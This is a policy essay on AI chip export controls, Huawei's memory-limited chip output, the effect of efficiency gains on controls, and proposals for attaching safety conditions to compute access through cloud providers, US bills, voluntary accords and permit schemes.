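High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's output. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before US controls on it took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year, and estimates that few of Huawei's chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

| Huawei chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
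|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of these chips therefore depend on foreign memory. Half of them use slower memory, which is better suited to processing the user's text than to generating the reply.

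Manufacturing yield, the share of chips that come out without fatal defects, is another limit. If defects fall randomly on a wafer, the yield is roughly

e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the piece of silicon. Huawei's 910C used two pieces of about 6.65 square centimetres each, and the 950 uses two of about 4. Suppose there are 0.2 defects per square centimetre. The larger piece works 26% of the time and the smaller one 45%, so the same wafer gives about 1.7 times as much working silicon. This is probably why Huawei made the pieces smaller, but it leaves less room for circuits on each chip. Huawei's foundry, SMIC, also can't get EUV machines, and its best process in mass production fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as the one Nvidia uses for its newest chips.

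The 950DT is about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The comparison in H100-equivalents is a little unfair to Huawei, though, because memory bandwidth often matters more than speed when a model generates text. If the 950DT costs around $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Huawei also links thousands of chips into one system to make up for their individual weakness. But its software is less mature, so its customers probably get less of the advertised performance than Nvidia's do.

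There are no equally good figures for other Chinese chip designers such as Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of the high-bandwidth memory from CXMT, China's largest memory maker. If so, Huawei's rivals can't add much unless they have stockpiles or use slower memory.

Although the Chinese memory maker CXMT is expanding fast, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's. The US government can respond to Chinese domestic production by restricting memory and chipmaking tools, and on these estimates that response is working fairly well.

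### Doing the same work with less computing

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth of an American rival's computing power, and that the amount needed falls as fast as the cost. The developer can match what the rival does today after t years, where

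13^t = 10

t = ln 10 / ln 13 ≈ 2.30 / 2.56 ≈ 0.9

So it makes up a tenfold disadvantage in about eleven months, without getting a single extra chip.

This probably understates how long catching up takes. Part of the fall in cost comes from better chips, which the developer may not be able to buy. If chips account for a 1.5-fold improvement each year, software accounts for the other 8.7-fold, and catching up takes nearly 13 months. The estimate is also for the cost of running a model at a given level, and the computing needed to train one may fall at a different rate.

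If the American rival uses the same improvements, its computing power also goes 13 times as far after a year, and it still has ten times as much. The Chinese developer therefore stays about eleven months behind.

The American developer's lead grows if it also adds chips faster than the Chinese one. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the American developer grows at that rate and the Chinese one only 1.5-fold a year, the tenfold gap becomes almost 28-fold after two years. Software improvements alone, at 8.7-fold a year, would then take about 1.5 years to close that gap.

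If two companies have equally good models, the one with more computing power can serve more users, run more agents and try more experiments. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but argued that total computing capacity would matter more than benchmark scores for the economy and for technological leadership.

How much efficiency weakens a control therefore depends on what the control is for. A control meant to keep the US ahead can keep working for years, but one meant to stop a rival from ever reaching some dangerous level of capability can only delay it, by about a year for each tenfold difference in computing power on these figures.

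Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that many military uses never needed much computing. Ukraine's army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on processors roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. This is a strong objection to the idea that chip controls can stop military AI in general. It's weaker against controls that target only the largest models, because more computing still seems to help with uses such as advanced cyberattacks.

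The US government could respond to efficiency gains by lowering its performance limits each year. But the limits would eventually cover ordinary computers, which would make enforcement much harder. Gupta and Reddie would rather regulate what systems can demonstrably do, but border officials can't test a model before it is built.

### Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI

Chinese open-weight models handled about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, which some people take as proof that the controls failed. Others think the controls work, because those models are still some months behind the best American ones.

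The OpenRouter figure shows that Chinese models are good and cheap enough for many of the platform's customers. It is little evidence about Chinese chips, since anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on Nvidia hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that most of DeepSeek's output came from Western chips. The OpenRouter figure also doesn't show how popular these models would have been without the controls. The models might have been even better, or their developers might have had less reason to make them efficient and give them away.

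The number of months by which Chinese models trail American ones measures capability more directly, but it doesn't show what caused the lag. American developers had a head start and more money, so they would probably be ahead without any controls. Measuring the controls' effect would require knowing how far behind Chinese models would be if their developers could buy freely, which nobody can observe. Some buyers also got around the controls throughout, so the lag doesn't show what stricter controls would have achieved.

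The amount of computing power is closer to what the controls are meant to affect. These rough figures compare the main sources of computing power available to Chinese companies with Nvidia's output.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | Total to the end of 2025 |
| Computing rented abroad | 670,000 | In use around May 2026 |
| Huawei's production | 880,000 | 2026 |
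| Chips BIS approved for China | about 880,000 | December 2025 to May 2026, mostly undelivered |
| Nvidia's production | 23 million | 2026 |

The approvals come from licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published. Even if every approved chip arrived, China's four sources would total about 3.1 million chips, or 13% of what Nvidia makes in one year. Evasion therefore matters a great deal to China's supply but does not bring it close to America's. According to Epoch AI, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Some of this gap would exist even without the controls, because American companies spend more on data centres.

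There is also evidence that the shortage is holding Chinese AI companies back. One writer came to this view after visiting several of the leading companies, and cited an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese AI industry (Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*). DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but had to go back to Nvidia's, even after Huawei sent engineers to help.

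That is some of the best evidence available, because a developer lost time when it used a domestic substitute. It suggests that the controls have slowed Chinese AI, but a delay of a few months in one company's model is consistent with either a small overall effect or a fairly large one.

### Whether controls speed up substitution

Critics say the controls create a protected market for Huawei. Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to a *Financial Times* report in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Chinese developers who have to run their models on Huawei's chips also find faults in its software, which Huawei can then fix. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models for users and are starting to train some. Meituan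 says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats whether this is technically plausible as an open question.

Chris McGuire, a former US official, argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. China had been working on its own chips for years before the current AI boom, so some of Huawei's growth would have happened without the controls.

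Much of the disagreement comes from treating all the controls as one policy. A ban on selling Nvidia's chips gives Huawei more customers, while a ban on selling memory and chipmaking tools keeps it from supplying them. As long as Huawei is short of memory, extra orders mostly lengthen its queue or raise its prices. Over several years, the money from those orders can pay for new memory factories and better software, so critics who say the chip ban helps Huawei could be right about 2032 even if they are wrong about 2026.

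If the controls were the main cause of substitution, relaxing them should slow it. The United States partly relaxed them when it approved H200 sales to China, but Beijing held up the imports and kept telling state-funded data centres to buy Chinese chips. The Chinese government now protects Huawei's market by choice, and Washington can't remove that protection by allowing more chip sales.

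## Attaching safety conditions to access

The access controls governments used most in 2026 sort buyers by nationality, ownership or usefulness to the state. Governments could also use access to make AI developers safer, by letting them train or release a powerful model only if they meet certain requirements. Several bills in the US Congress would do something like this, mostly by setting conditions on a model's release. The idea started further up the supply chain, with the companies that rent out computing power.

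### Cloud providers as a checkpoint

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) set out the original proposal, which was for governments to use cloud providers to help oversee AI developers. Regulators mostly have to rely on what developers tell them, and developers may have reasons to leave things out. But a developer that rents its chips can't easily hide a large training run from the company that owns them. Governments already use airlines and banks in this way, requiring airlines to verify passengers' identities and sometimes deny boarding, and banks to keep records and block illicit transfers.

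Suppose a start-up wants to rent 30,000 H100s for four months. Under the full proposal, the cloud provider would do the following:

1. It verifies who the start-up is before the work begins.
2. It records how much computing the start-up uses, and whether the chips are training a model or running one.
3. It reports the training run to the government if the total passes a threshold.
4. It cuts the start-up off, or refuses to host the finished model, if the start-up lacks a licence that the law requires.

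The provider would also have to protect the model from thieves.

A common threshold is 10²⁶ operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and 30.8 million H100-hours. The start-up's chips would run for 87.6 million hours, so at the same rate they would perform

3.8 × 10²⁵ × 87.6 / 30.8 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations

and the run would just qualify. At $2 per chip-hour it would cost $175 million, which a provider is unlikely to overlook.

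Providers already have the billing and hardware data for most of this. But Heim and colleagues accept that a provider can't check what data a customer trained a model on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without seeing the customer's code and data. So the provider can tell the government that a model needs examining, but someone else has to examine it. Heim and colleagues hope further research will let customers prove such things without revealing their secrets.

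The proposal works best when the developer and the provider are separate companies, but Google and Meta train models in their own data centres. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover internal use too, but the company would then be reporting on itself, which is the problem the proposal was meant to solve.

### What governments have adopted

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, would have required American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this to American customers and add verification and enforcement. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The closest thing to it now is the November 2026 rule on remote access, which requires data centres to investigate their customers. That rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters, so training its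 models more safely would not exempt a Chinese company.

American safety requirements have come from the states instead. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Only the Illinois law requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). California is still working out how to implement its law a year after passing it, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the state's choices to affect AI policy elsewhere. All three laws regulate developers directly rather than through their suppliers.

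The European Union's AI Act gives the Commission a stronger power, which is to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model if necessary.

### Three bills and Amodei's plan

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals before it, none of which had become law. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would also leave stronger state laws in place. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a fourth proposal in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

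| Proposal | What the government could stop | Who would test | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Release of any advanced model without approval | Independent organisations | Conditions for a licence |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Release of a model, or growth in capability that is too fast | Government evaluators inside companies | Safety standards set by the government |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Models it finds dangerous | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
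| Amodei's plan | Risky training | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | Mandatory risk assessments |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to an export licence, since a developer would need permission before every release. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In June, the administration used a power that Congress had created for other purposes to put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5. Under a licensing law, developers would at least know in advance that they needed approval.

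The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican, goes furthest. Government evaluators would test models even before a company used them internally. This matters because a company might use a dangerous model for months to write code and run experiments before selling it. The regulator could also make developers accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Chips are an input, so the regulator could apparently cap the computing power a developer uses for its next model. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

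Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. But the commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately.

The FRONTIER Act has changed a good deal since July. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, explains that the first version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with higher tiers for developers that spend more on AI. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called that version "still a visibility bill at heart". The first version relied on transparency, audits and incident reports, backed by an emergency power, and overrode some state law. The revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, hasn't formally joined it.

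Amodei's plan would apply the condition earliest, because the government could block risky training before a model existed to release. Although he opposes a general pause, he also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a company builds a new model every 180 days and each depends on the last, a 75-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 42%.

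A developer can generally challenge a federal agency's refusal under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges overturn arbitrary decisions. Congress exempted export controls from that kind of review, so a developer refused under an ordinary licensing law would probably have a better chance in court than one whose model was blocked by an export control. The SAFE AI Act would provide "due process" and civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

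### The White House accord

The Trump administration's own safety commitments are voluntary. President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, according to *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

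The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. Without a standard, an auditor can still find problems, but a company can more easily dispute whether they count as problems. Auditors also have some reason to be lenient, because the companies hire them.

Because the accord is voluntary, a company that misses a deadline doesn't automatically lose a licence, a contract or its chips. But the government has already shut down access to one company's models and excluded that company from Pentagon systems, so other companies may not feel entirely free to ignore the accord. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other advocacy groups argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The groups want mandatory audits and binding standards.

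### Stale thresholds and fixed costs

Any rule of this kind has to define which developers it covers, usually by training compute. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations still easily covers the leading developers, since Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, put the largest training runs close to 10²⁷.

The threshold may miss developers who come later, because better software reduces the computing needed for a given ability. If that need falls 8.7-fold a year, which was the estimate for running models and may be too high for training, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.3 × 10²⁴ the year after. That last training run would be far below the threshold, and about 120 H100s could complete it in a year.

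Gupta and Reddie's objection to chip controls also applies here. Training compute measures how expensive a model was to build, not what it can do, so a compute threshold can exempt a small military model while covering a large harmless one. They also expect developers to design around any threshold officials set.

The usual reply is that the threshold only determines whom to test. The developer of a harmless model that exceeds it loses some time and money, and the tests then determine whether the model is safe. This answers the objection about harmless large models, but a threshold still misses dangerous small ones. The July FRONTIER Act made evasion somewhat harder by counting later modifications towards the total, so a developer couldn't stay under the threshold by training a model in two halves. Still, a threshold is probably best at catching new dangers that appear first in the largest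 models, which gives governments perhaps a year or two to prepare before smaller developers can build models with the same dangers.

Another worry is that compliance costs weigh more heavily on smaller developers. If testing and secure facilities cost $20 million a year, they would take up 0.1% of a $20 billion AI budget but 10% of a $200 million one. Gupta and Reddie point out that smaller laboratories and public-interest researchers often can't afford such costs.

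Supporters answer by exempting small companies. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Rep. Obernolte's office defends the July bill by saying that it covers only developers with large AI budgets. Heim and colleagues similarly expect little effect on competition from rules that apply only to customers running workloads worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that can rent 30,000 H100s is not a small business. This argument seems mostly right, but a company just over the threshold would pay nearly as much to comply as Google, and companies near it may choose to stay just below. Tiers with lighter duties for the smallest covered companies would help.

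### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Economists use this term for a regulator that serves the industry it is meant to control. An established company can gain from strict rules if it already meets them and its competitors don't. Anthropic has safety staff and already tests its models for dangerous abilities, so requiring every AI company to do the same would cost it less than most others.

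Other critics have accused Anthropic of wanting rules that are too weak. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. If Hashim is right, Anthropic was protecting its business by asking for less regulation.

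Both accusations are about motive, but the content of the rules seems a better guide. Amodei's November plan would let the government block Anthropic's own training and make the company wait before using its best model. If Anthropic were in the lead, it would lose a lot from both, so the plan doesn't look like one meant only to burden competitors. Sacks could still be right about the result, because large companies often become good at influencing their regulators.

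Supporters of binding rules answer that the government should write them. In its letter, published weeks before Sacks made his charge, Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set standards, with independent evaluations. This would keep Anthropic from writing its own test, but officials could still rely on the companies for technical advice or hope to work for them later. Gupta and Reddie add that whoever controls the data centres strongly influences what evidence regulators see.

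Officials can abuse these powers without help from industry. A federal judge found that the government had used laws about sabotage and supply chains to retaliate against Anthropic for its public criticism. A law that lets officials block a model for being unsafe would give them a much more natural excuse for retaliation. Gupta and Reddie cite the end of the AI Diffusion Rule as an example of safety aims getting lost. The Commerce Department's reasons for dropping the rule didn't address the dangerous uses it was supposed to prevent. Gupta and Reddie think this was possible because nobody had defined those uses precisely enough.

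### Moving to a country without conditions

A developer that dislikes one country's conditions can train its model in another. Heim and colleagues therefore think cloud oversight can succeed only if many countries adopt it.

The concession formula shows how costly a single country can make its conditions before a developer would do better to move abroad. Suppose a training run is worth $1 billion to a developer if it takes place in the United States, but $850 million if it moves abroad, because of delays and worse hardware. The US government can then impose conditions that cost the developer up to $150 million. If the main alternatives adopt similar conditions and the run would be worth only $400 million elsewhere, the limit rises to $600 million.

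The shortage of chips and electricity makes it harder for developers to avoid safety conditions by moving abroad. A developer can't move 30,000 chips' worth of training to another country next month if the data centres there are full and a new grid connection takes years. The United States could also attach safety conditions to its chip exports, so that they applied to data centres in Malaysia or the UAE. But this would take up some of the leverage it now uses to keep Chinese companies out and get investment, and it wouldn't cover models trained on Chinese chips.

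### Permits for computing

Bornstein and Bedi instead propose a cap-and-trade scheme modelled on pollution permits, where a government hands out a limited number of allowances and companies trade them. The scheme is meant to make AI more efficient, reduce its emissions and help academics and small companies compete.

They describe two common ways to give out free allowances. Under *grandfathering*, a company's allowance depends on its past use:

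allowance = γ × past use

where γ is less than 1, so the total shrinks. Suppose two companies each used 100 units of computing last year and γ is 0.9. Each gets 90. If the first finds a way to manage with 70, it can sell 20 to the second, which then uses 110. Together they use 180 units instead of 200, and the more efficient company gets paid.

Grandfathering rewards companies that used a lot in the past. *Benchmarking* instead multiplies a company's current output by the amount of computing that an efficient company would need per unit of output, and by an adjustment factor:

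allowance = output × benchmark × adjustment

A company that needs less than the benchmark can sell its spare allowances. But since output has no limit, total computing can still grow as companies serve more users. Governments accept this kind of growth with pollution because a stricter limit might drive factories abroad, and safety conditions might drive AI companies abroad in the same way.

Bornstein and Bedi prove that their system reduces the computing that companies use to run models, but they don't claim that it identifies dangerous models, and a price is badly suited to that. Suppose 20 units of computing are for sale. A university would pay $5 million for them to study model safety, and a careless developer would pay $500 million because it expects to earn more than that from a model that could also help people make biological weapons. The developer gets the units because it bids more,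 but its bid is based on what the model is worth to the developer and leaves out the harm to everyone else.

The government could in theory add a tax equal to the expected harm. To set the tax, though, officials would have to examine what the developer was building, and by then they could decide whether to allow it. Bornstein and Bedi also mention a deposit that developers would get back, with interest, if their model caused no safety problems. This would work for modest harms. But if a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, a $1 billion deposit would cost its developer only $10 million on average, while the expected harm is $1 billion. The deposit would have to be $100 billion to match the harm, and very few companies could pay that. The SAFE AI Act's liability rules have the same weakness, since a company can't pay out more than it has.

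A permit scheme could include safety conditions by selling only to developers that had passed the safety tests. The price would then determine which of them got the computing power.

### Restraining whoever decides

Someone must have the power to refuse access, whether the commerce secretary or a cloud provider following orders. Four safeguards would make that power harder to abuse.

The first is published criteria. A developer should be able to find out which results would block its model before it spends $175 million on training. Officials can publish what the tests measure and what counts as failing, while keeping the exact questions secret so that developers don't train their models to answer them. Writing these criteria is harder than it sounds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law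 on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

Deadlines are needed because an official can refuse a model simply by never reviewing it. Deciding what happens when a deadline passes is difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised one proposal that let developers release a model if the government hadn't finished testing it in time, because the requirement would then be only as strong as the agency's capacity. If each test takes a team 60 days, three teams can test 18 models a year, so six of 24 new models would be released untested. Blocking untested models instead would let a government stop a company's products by underfunding the testers. A reasonable compromise might be to allow one extension, with written reasons, and to charge developers a fee that pays for enough teams.

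Independent review has to be quick to be useful. Anthropic waited almost seven months from its formal designation as a supply chain risk to the appeals court's ruling, and a leading model can become out of date in that time. Emergency orders could expire after a few weeks unless a judge renewed them. The government could then still act fast on a real danger, but officials would have to justify a long ban.

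Finally, the government should disclose its decisions, including approvals. The public learned how many AI chips BIS had approved for China only when a House committee released the licence records, months after the approvals. If the government regularly published who applied, what officials decided and why, outsiders could check whether it treated similar developers alike. Officials could leave out trade secrets and details that would help attackers. The same record should list officials' financial interests in the companies they judge, and any investment or political favour a company offered while its application was pending.
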